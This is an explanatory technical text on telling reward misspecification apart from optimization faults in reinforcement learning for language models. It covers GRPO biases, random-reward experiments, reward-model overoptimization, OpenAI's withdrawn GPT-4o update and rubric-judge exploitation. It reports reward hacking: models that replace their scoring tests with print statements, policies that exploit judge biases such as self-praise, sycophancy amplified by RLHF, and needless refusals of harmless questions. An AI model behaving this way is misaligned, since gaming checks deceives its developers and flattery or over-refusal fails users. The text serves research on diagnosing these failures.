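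In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models gave better answers but still exploited the reward. The researchers trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weak model to check each answer against a list of criteria. All three ended with similar scores on the written reward. A stronger panel of judges scored the larger models higher, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at about the same rate for all three. Someone who looked only at the panel's scores might have concluded that increasing model size was fixing the exploitation.

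Trends can reverse as optimization continues. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a method that generates several answers and keeps the one that a learned reward model scores highest. In some cases, true quality fell or stayed flat as the number of answers increased, then suddenly rose. In those cases, a test that used only small numbers of answers would have made the reward model look worse than it was with more answers.

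*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found a reversal in the other direction. Two small language models trained on programming problems had permission to edit the tests that scored them. During the first ten or so training steps, they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then solved the problems honestly until about step 25, when they discovered that replacing the tests with simple print statements worked. After that, they mostly cheated. This happened with all five seeds for both models.

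An engineer who stopped at step 20 would have seen the cheating fade and might have concluded that the reward was sound. An engineer who instead keeps training and saves a copy of the policy every few steps can later score the honest and cheating policies under the same written reward.

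## Language models: separating the reward from the training algorithm

Sometimes a reward gives two behaviours the same score, and the training algorithm determines which one the model learns. An algorithm can also change a model's behaviour when the reward contains no useful information. Language models trained on questions with checkable answers provide clear examples, because their reward is simple enough that we can work out what it favours.

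### How GRPO updates a model

In this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, which Çağatan and Zhao also used in their gridworlds. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative to PPO that uses fewer computing resources. PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate.

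As in the gridworlds, an answer's score is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the correct ones get positive scores and the wrong ones negative scores.

Training then changes the model in small steps to increase this quantity:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ]

G is the number of answers in the group, Lᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its score. For each token, ρᵢₜ is its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. This ratio starts at 1 but changes if the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch of answers. The clip term limits those updates. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer more than 20% above its original value doesn't increase the objective any further.

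The reward affects only Aᵢ. The division by length and the clipping are part of the algorithm, and each can change what the model learns.

### Wrong answers that grow longer

DeepSeek's model R1-Zero gave steadily longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division by length may explain part of the growth.

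Suppose two wrong answers both have a score of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. GRPO spreads the penalty over the tokens, so each token of the short answer gets −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001, a tenth as much. When answers are correct, GRPO reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly than each token of a long one.

A small example shows what this can do. Suppose a model chooses among three complete answers, with one adjustable number setting the probability of each, and the group is large. The table shows where probability moves in the first small step, as a percentage of the total that moves:

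| Answer | Probability before | Score per token | Change with GRPO | Change without dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 20% | +0.002 | +40 | +100 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 40% | −0.005 | −100 | −50 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 40% | −0.0005 | +60 | −50 |

GRPO raises the probability of the long wrong answer more than that of the correct one, even though the long wrong answer earns zero reward. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so strongly penalising the short wrong answer raises the other two, and the penalty on the long wrong answer is too weak to stop its probability from rising. Once the short wrong answer is rare, training favours the correct answer over the long wrong one. The bias therefore matters most while the model still makes many mistakes.

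Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), replaces the answer's length with a constant and stops dividing by the standard deviation. They compared the two algorithms on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same mathematics questions and 0-or-1 reward. With both algorithms, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose, so the bias doesn't explain all the growth. With GRPO, but not with Dr. GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off. On five test sets, the correction made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same.

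This comparison changed two terms at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the length term. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence. It derives the same bias and reports that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used both correct and wrong answers than when it used only correct ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. In groups of 16 answers without the division, a question that the model gets right half the time produces scores that are on average 4.3 times as large as those from a question it gets right once. With the division, the ratio is 2.1. Verma's statement that very easy and very hard questions get larger scores than evenly split ones is true of the single correct answer to the hard question, but not of the average size of that question's scores. The single correct answer scores 3.87, compared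 with 1 for a correct answer to the evenly split question.

A long wrong answer earns the same reward as a short one. If the model could have found the correct answer but learns to give a long wrong one, that is an optimization failure. If the model can't answer the question correctly, only the training algorithm favours long wrong answers over short ones.

### Higher scores from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's improvement during training comes from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with five different rewards, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and keeping the other settings the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

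| Reward | What earns a point | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the original model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The reward for wrong answers is misspecified, since a model that maximized it would get every training question wrong. Accuracy still rose, so this is another case in which training stopped far from the optimum and hid a bad reward. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that earning the reward still required the model to write a complete solution with a readable answer.

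The coin flip is harder to explain because it contains no information about the answers. Changing the chance of a reward made little difference unless the chance was zero, in which case accuracy stayed the same. Even at one in a thousand, accuracy eventually rose by a similar amount, although with 64 questions per batch and 16 answers each, only about one question per batch would have had a rewarded answer.

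Other models responded differently. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a tendency to write Python code in the solution, even though the model cannot run it.

| Model | Answers with Python before training | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without Python | Effect of spurious rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | Large gains |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Clear gains from the format and wrong-answer rewards |
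| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Worse with the format and wrong-answer rewards |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | Roughly flat |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | Little gain, or a loss |

(For the first model's accuracy without Python, the paper gives 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% fits its overall score of 49.4%.)

Random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained Python to as much as 95.6%. If every answer had used Python and 60.9% of them had been correct, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the actual gain. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

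### How clipping could favour old habits

Random rewards are as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it, so the changes cancel on average. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability leaves the allowed range, GRPO ignores updates that would push it further outside but still applies those that push it back toward the range.

With ε = 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has a clipping range of 0.68 to 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit, and clipping can only limit how far its probability falls. A token that starts at 0.02 has a range of 0.016 to 0.024 and can easily cross either limit. The model should therefore become more confident in what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B often includes Python.

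When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the average token probability stayed roughly constant and accuracy no longer rose reliably. This supports their explanation, although some runs without clipping improved by chance. In other runs, they avoided clipping by changing the batch sizes. Those results were flat, but they are weaker evidence because the runs made only an eighth as many updates.

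*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the claim that clipping affects how varied a model's answers are. Removing only the upper clipping limit made answers more varied when rewards were random. With real rewards, the same change left them less varied, because learning to avoid wrong answers had a stronger effect. An engineer who looked only at the run with real rewards could miss the effect of clipping.

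### The dispute over memorized answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the random rewards mainly helped the model recall test answers it had already seen. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the rate was 0% for both models.

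They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. This counts against the idea that Qwen improves under any reward just because it is good at mathematics. But the experiment differed from the original in more than the lack of memorized answers, because the new problems were long calculations and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

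Shao and colleagues' own results on newer questions support the same conclusion. On a 2024 mathematics competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Memorization and clipping could both be involved. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorized answers, which already have a high probability. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about whether clipping strengthens memorization or a useful way of solving problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorization.

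Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that neither explanation is sufficient. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal, although it does make the model's answers less varied. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain. They cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

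The reported starting score may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the models before reinforcement learning than other evaluations did. Part of the apparent improvement could come from the model learning the format of the test.

Liu and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on the same 500 problems with its standard prompt template, 69.0% with no template, and 0% with the template used for R1-Zero. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, it scored about 70.8% after training with random rewards, hardly more than the untrained model scored without a template. Training with correct rewards raised its score to 78.5%, which is harder to explain by format alone.

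*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and calls it unresolved, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still give clipping as the explanation. Whichever account is right, the coin flip can't have taught the model any mathematics, so an improvement on a familiar test is weak evidence that a reward is good.

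### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large training systems usually generate answers with one program and update the model with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can give different probabilities for the same token even when they load identical weights, because they round numbers and order their calculations differently.

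Most of these differences are small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the largest could reach 1.0, meaning one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

GRPO's update assumes that the model in the training program wrote the answers. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 2% and the training program gives it 0.1%, the token will appear 20 times as often as the training program's probabilities imply, and its total effect on the update will be 20 times what it should be. *FP8-RL* (2026) notes that this mismatch can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. An engineer who looks only at the reward curve might blame the reward or the learning rate.

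One fix is to reduce the rounding errors. *FP8-RL* reports that Qi and colleagues traced much of the problem to BF16, a common number format, and found that using FP16 in both programs brought the programs' probabilities much closer together. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 has three more bits of precision, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller. The tradeoff is that FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers.

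Another fix is to multiply each token's update by a correction weight:

w = probability in the training program / probability in the sampling program

In the example, w = 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, which cancels the extra pushes. If the two probabilities were swapped, w would be 20, and a few such tokens could dominate an update. *QaRL* (2026) describes preventing this by capping the weight or by discarding answers whose weight is too large. A cap makes training steadier but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

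Correcting each token separately also ignores how the preceding text was generated, and small errors add up over a long answer. If the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by independent random errors of about 0.01 per token, the total error over 10,000 tokens will typically be about 1, so the ratio for the whole answer will be off by a factor of about 2.7.

Some mismatches arise because the recorded token probabilities are not the ones the sampler used. Many samplers exclude the least likely tokens and rescale the rest. If the excluded tokens had a total probability of 10%, a token with an original probability of 0.50 now has a 0.56 chance of being picked. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends that the sampler return the probabilities it used. The paper also distinguishes numerical errors, which stay about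 the same during training, from the lag that arises when the trainer's weights have been updated but the sampler's have not. That lag grows with the size of the updates.

The quickest test is to run both programs on the same answers before any update and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. If these differ substantially, the engineer can remove the mismatch and repeat the run with the same reward function. If the collapse disappears, the software caused it.

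### Changing the reward or the algorithm as a control

These cases suggest four checks. They detect different faults, so passing one doesn't clear the algorithm.

| Check | Length bias | Clipping bias | Sampling mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Random reward | Mostly hidden | Can show | Mostly hidden |
| Same reward, changed algorithm or software | Shows if the length division is gone | Shows if clipping is off | Shows if the probabilities match |
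| Expected update by hand | Shows | Shows the direction, but the size is disputed | Shows if both probabilities are known |

With a constant reward, every GRPO score is zero, so the model should not change. If it does, something other than the reward is training it, such as a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or a bug. This check is quick, so it makes sense to run it before the others.

A random reward allows updates but carries no information about which answers are good. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that it is the only reward in the experiment whose scores don't depend on what the model wrote. If a behaviour becomes more common under both the random reward and the real one, the real reward may not be its cause. The engineer needs to run several seeds, because a model can also drift by chance under random rewards. The lay summary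 of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as controls, along with tests on several model families.

The random run would probably not reveal the length bias. In that run, a long answer is as likely to be rewarded as a short one, so its equally weak rewards cancel its weaker penalties. The bias appears only when the reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

The prompts matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A control run should therefore use the same prompts as the real one.

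Running the same reward under another algorithm can catch the length bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used this check when comparing models trained on only correct or only wrong answers. Length bias could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers repeated it with Liu and colleagues' correction. The trends stayed the same, so length bias probably doesn't explain them.

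The second algorithm must not share the suspected fault. Liu and colleagues examined five popular implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's published formula does not. An engineer who switched from GRPO to one of these would still have seen wrong answers grow longer, and might have blamed the reward.

Calculating the expected update avoids this problem if the engineer starts from the code rather than the published formula. In the example with three answers, a few lines of arithmetic were enough to show the length bias. Calculating how much an effect matters over hundreds of updates is harder, which is partly why Shao et al. and Chen et al. disagree about clipping.

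If the behaviour persists under algorithms that don't share a fault, the reward is the more likely cause. Yao and colleagues, for example, used a reward for one exact refusal, and all three algorithms they tried led to frequent reward hacking.

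## Language models: separating the reward model from the policy trained on it

A program can check the answer to a mathematics question, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks like this, AI companies often use a reward model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a language model learns to give each response a score r, so that the response people prefer tends to score higher. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

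P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the reward model scores one response 1 point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring response. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

For language models, the written reward is itself learned, so faults can enter in more places. Each step between what people want and what the policy does needs its own check.

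| Link | Example of a fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| From what people want to what raters or users record | Raters prefer a confident wrong answer | Fresh ratings from people with more time or knowledge |
| From the recorded preferences to the reward model's scores | The reward model overrates apologies | Agreement with people on pairs it did not train on |
| From the scores to the policy's behaviour | The policy misses responses that would score higher | Choosing the best of n samples by score, without training |

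A fault in either of the first two links can make the reward misspecified. If only the third link fails, the problem is in the learning.

### Checking the ratings and the reward model

New ratings help only if the new raters can notice what the first raters missed. In one well-known case, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. New raters watching from the same camera angle would have made the same mistake.

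The second link, from ratings to reward model, can fail even when the ratings are good. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

Testing the reward model on new pairs of responses may not reveal such a fault because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, optimization can favour the responses that the reward model overrates. A more specific test uses pairs that differ in only one feature. For *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and only one response in each pair used the word "AI" often. Three reward models designed to be robust all favoured the responses that used it often, one of them in 96.8% of pairs.

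Testing one feature at a time can also miss part of the problem. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted formatting from 18,537 responses and kept the words. Removing headers and bold type lowered the average score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the two separate effects.

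### Choosing the best of n samples

To test the third link, the engineer takes the policy from before reinforcement learning, samples n responses to each prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't update the policy, so a bias in the update rule can't affect the result. If the fault is more common in the chosen responses than in all the samples, the training algorithm isn't needed to explain it.

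Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the theory behind this check. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the fraction of the policy's responses that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of n then changes the rate of agreement by

n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

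Agreement becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses. A similar result provably holds for the ideal policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

The highest scores can favour a behaviour that the average score does not. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and half agree. The reward model gives every correction 1 point. It gives 0 to most agreeing answers, but 5 to the one in twenty that also flatters the user. On pairs with one answer of each kind, it prefers the correction 95% of the time, which looks excellent. Choosing the best of n gives a different picture:

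| Samples per prompt (n) | Chosen answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 64 | 80% |

The answers become more honest with a small n but worse than at the start with a large one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same pattern and attributes the decline to unusual responses that the reward model misjudges. The engineer should therefore try several values of n.

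A clean best-of-n result is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning can reach responses that the original policy almost never produces. A response with a probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 8,000 samples. If the best-of-n responses look fine but the trained policy's don't, the engineer can use the reward model to score the policy's bad responses and some good ones. If the bad ones score higher, the reward model is at fault, regardless of how the policy found them.

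The same samples can reveal poor training. If the best of 16 samples scores higher on average than the trained policy's responses, training has missed some of the available reward. When training includes a KL penalty, the engineer has to subtract the penalty from both scores before comparing them. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16.

### Overoptimization

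Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on optimizing a reward model too far, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

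The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and optimized policies, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

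Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d is a poor measure for comparing the two. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The gold score also declined under best-of-n, which involves no policy training, and this supports using best-of-n as a check.

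Random noise in the reward model can't easily explain the decline in true score. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the reward model's score is then a gain in true score, so more optimization would still raise the true score. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better across the range of lengths in the training data, but not beyond it.

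The experiment doesn't test whether ratings match what people want, because the gold model defines what counts as good. Gao and colleagues note that with real ratings the two can differ, which would add another source of overoptimization.

### What later work changed

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the results.

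Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. With few comparisons, letting the policy move further soon stops helping.

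Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest reward models, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Under the formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons helps slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of samples, but did not train any policies.

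More comparisons can repair the second link, but they can't repair the first if the new raters make the same mistakes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues did train policies, to test whether an engineer can predict the effect of changing a reward model. Their forecast for a behaviour f is

change in f ≈ κ × Cov(f, Δr)

Δr is the new reward model's score minus the old one's, and κ depends on how much training follows. The covariance is computed from samples of the current policy and averaged over prompts. If half of the responses to a prompt contain a list, and the new model raises their scores by 0.4 more than the others', the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If only 2% contain a list, the covariance is about 0.008. The forecast therefore gives little information about behaviour that the policy rarely shows, even if the new reward model would score it highly.

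The researchers made controlled changes to how much a reward model valued features such as headers and lists, then ran 54 training runs. Over 200 steps, the forecast got the direction right for all 20 changes where that direction was consistent across starting policies. It also accounted for 82% of the variation in the main features. When the researchers replaced the reward model with ones trained on more data or built on another base model, the forecast accounted for 66%.

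Quality, measured by the gap between the reward model's score and the scores of two stronger models, was harder to predict. Over steps 20–30, the forecast ranked the controlled changes by their effect on this gap with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160–200 the correlation was −0.77, so the changes forecast to be best tended to be the worst. The ranking of the three replacement models did not reverse. An engineer who relies on samples from the starting policy should therefore repeat the check during training.

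The trained policies also did not reach the theoretical optimum. In theory, cutting the weight of the KL penalty to a quarter should eventually quadruple the change in formatting, but the change became only 1.9 times as large.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was clearly more sycophantic than the last. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

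In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines differently weighted reward signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

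If this is right, the first link failed, because a thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer at the time, which may differ from what helps them. According to the account, each change had also looked beneficial when tested alone. That could happen if, for example, an honest answer initially scores 1 point more than a flattering one and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

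OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward signal used the same kind of data, so the test was poorly suited to finding a fault in those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

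Outsiders can check very little of the diagnosis. The programmer Simon Willison called the first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). The second statement describes OpenAI's process in detail but gives no signal weights, rating data or results from training without the new thumbs signal. OpenAI could test its explanation by repeating the training without that signal. It could also sample answers from the earlier model and choose the best of n with the old and new combinations of signals. If only the new combination favoured flattery, the reward would be enough to explain the change.

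Shapira and colleagues show how a bias in human ratings can pass into a reward model and grow under optimization, which makes the explanation more plausible. But their experiments don't show that this happened in GPT-4o, where the other changes may also have contributed.

### Finding when a policy starts to exploit a judge

In some training, the reward comes from a language model that grades each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Such a judge may have several biases at once, and there is usually no direct measure of true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias to a judge:

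reward = original judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response, and 0 otherwise. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on instruction-following and medical questions with four different features for each, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings.

To locate the onset, they tracked the average gap between the full reward and the original judge's score, and the share of the highest-scoring responses that contained the feature. They smoothed both measures over five steps and looked for the first step at which each was past its threshold. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range.

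| Questions | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset, in training steps | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A certain format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

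The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means that good responses were more likely than bad ones to contain the feature. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the ratio was higher, perhaps because training on good responses also made the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly.

The reward was wrong from the first step in all eight settings. The onset is when the policy began to exploit it, and two settings had no onset, which shows that a policy may fail to discover a flaw. The onset does not mark a fall in quality either, because neither threshold requires the original judge's score to fall. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before reinforcement learning and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise, 44.4 with the bonus for certain words, and 43.2 with the bonus for blessing phrases.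 In the last two runs, exploitation seems to have removed most of the improvement without making the model worse than it was before training.

A real training run has no unbiased score for comparison, so Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether a language model agent could find the onset from the logs alone. Their best agent compared early and late responses and came within 20 steps of the onset on average. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

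### Separating new failures from old ones

A model that gives bad answers after reinforcement learning may have given them before. Yao and colleagues trained image-and-text models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, and tried to separate the failures that training created from those already present. For each question, they compared the model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They then calculated the failure rate among the answers whose written reward had risen. If this rate was higher than the overall failure rate, they concluded that training was creating failures.

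That conclusion doesn't follow from the two rates alone. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are failures after training. The reward rose for 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 are failures, so the failure rate is 50% where the reward rose and 30% overall. But all 20 might have been needless refusals before training too. One version of the reward adds 0.1 points for using more than five words, so a slightly longer refusal can earn more without being a new failure. A better measure would count the answers that were acceptable before training and failures afterwards.

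Yao and colleagues' other comparison comes closer to this, because a judge scored the old and new answers to each question from 0 to 10. For the smallest model with the simplest reward, the average score fell by 0.98 points. Scoring two of the untrained model's answers to each question in the same way would show how much of the difference between individual answers is due to chance.

The details of that simplest reward also help to explain the failures:

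| Type of question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The reward also subtracts 0.01 points per word. Before this penalty, answering a harmless question earns 3 points more than refusing it, and the penalty can't close that gap because responses stop at 256 tokens. A model that refuses a clearly harmless question has therefore failed to collect the available reward, although Yao and colleagues describe this reward as encouraging too many refusals.

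The answer changes if the model can't tell which questions are harmless. Let p be the probability that a question is risky. Ignoring the small terms for length, refusing earns more when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p)

which means p > 1/3. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 234 of 649 questions were risky, or 36%. A model that couldn't distinguish them at all would do best to refuse every question. This may be one reason why the smallest model had the highest failure rate.

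For ambiguous questions, the reward itself favours refusing. When Yao and colleagues included such questions, the smallest model's failure rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. The reward is also faulty on harmless questions, because it doesn't check whether an answer is correct. A wrong six-word answer earns 0.54 points more than a correct 60-word answer.

Another version of the reward looked for words describing the image's contents, as a way to check whether answers used the image. This raised the failure rate by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points across the four model sizes, compared with a reward that checked only the answer. On questions about charts, a checker with access to the image lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The two tests used different tasks, so the checker may not explain the whole difference. The judge that identified the failures was also a language model, and human ratings of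 a sample would show how often people agree with it.

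## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

An engineer who has traced the fault to the reward or to the learning can change that part and leave the other alone.

| Fault | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reward term favours unwanted behaviour | Rewrite the term | Lower the pit's reward from +20 |
| The reward leaves out a requirement | Add a constraint | Limit how long merging cars may wait |
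| The reward measures the wrong thing | Use a better measure | Reward short commutes, not average speed |
| The agent never finds the intended behaviour | Demonstrations or a staged curriculum | Start the +5 agent beside the goal, then move the start back |
| Rewards come too rarely or too late | Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged | Add a potential that rises toward the goal |
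| The agent is still improving when training stops | More training | Run Hopper for longer |

Many repairs for failed learning are the same changes used to test for it. For example, starting the +5 agent beside the goal lets it reach the goal by chance often enough to learn the goal's value.

### Repairing a wrong reward

A constraint is useful when the designer knows how much of something she will tolerate but not how heavily to penalize it. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes specifying behaviour this way. The agent's task becomes

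maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ c

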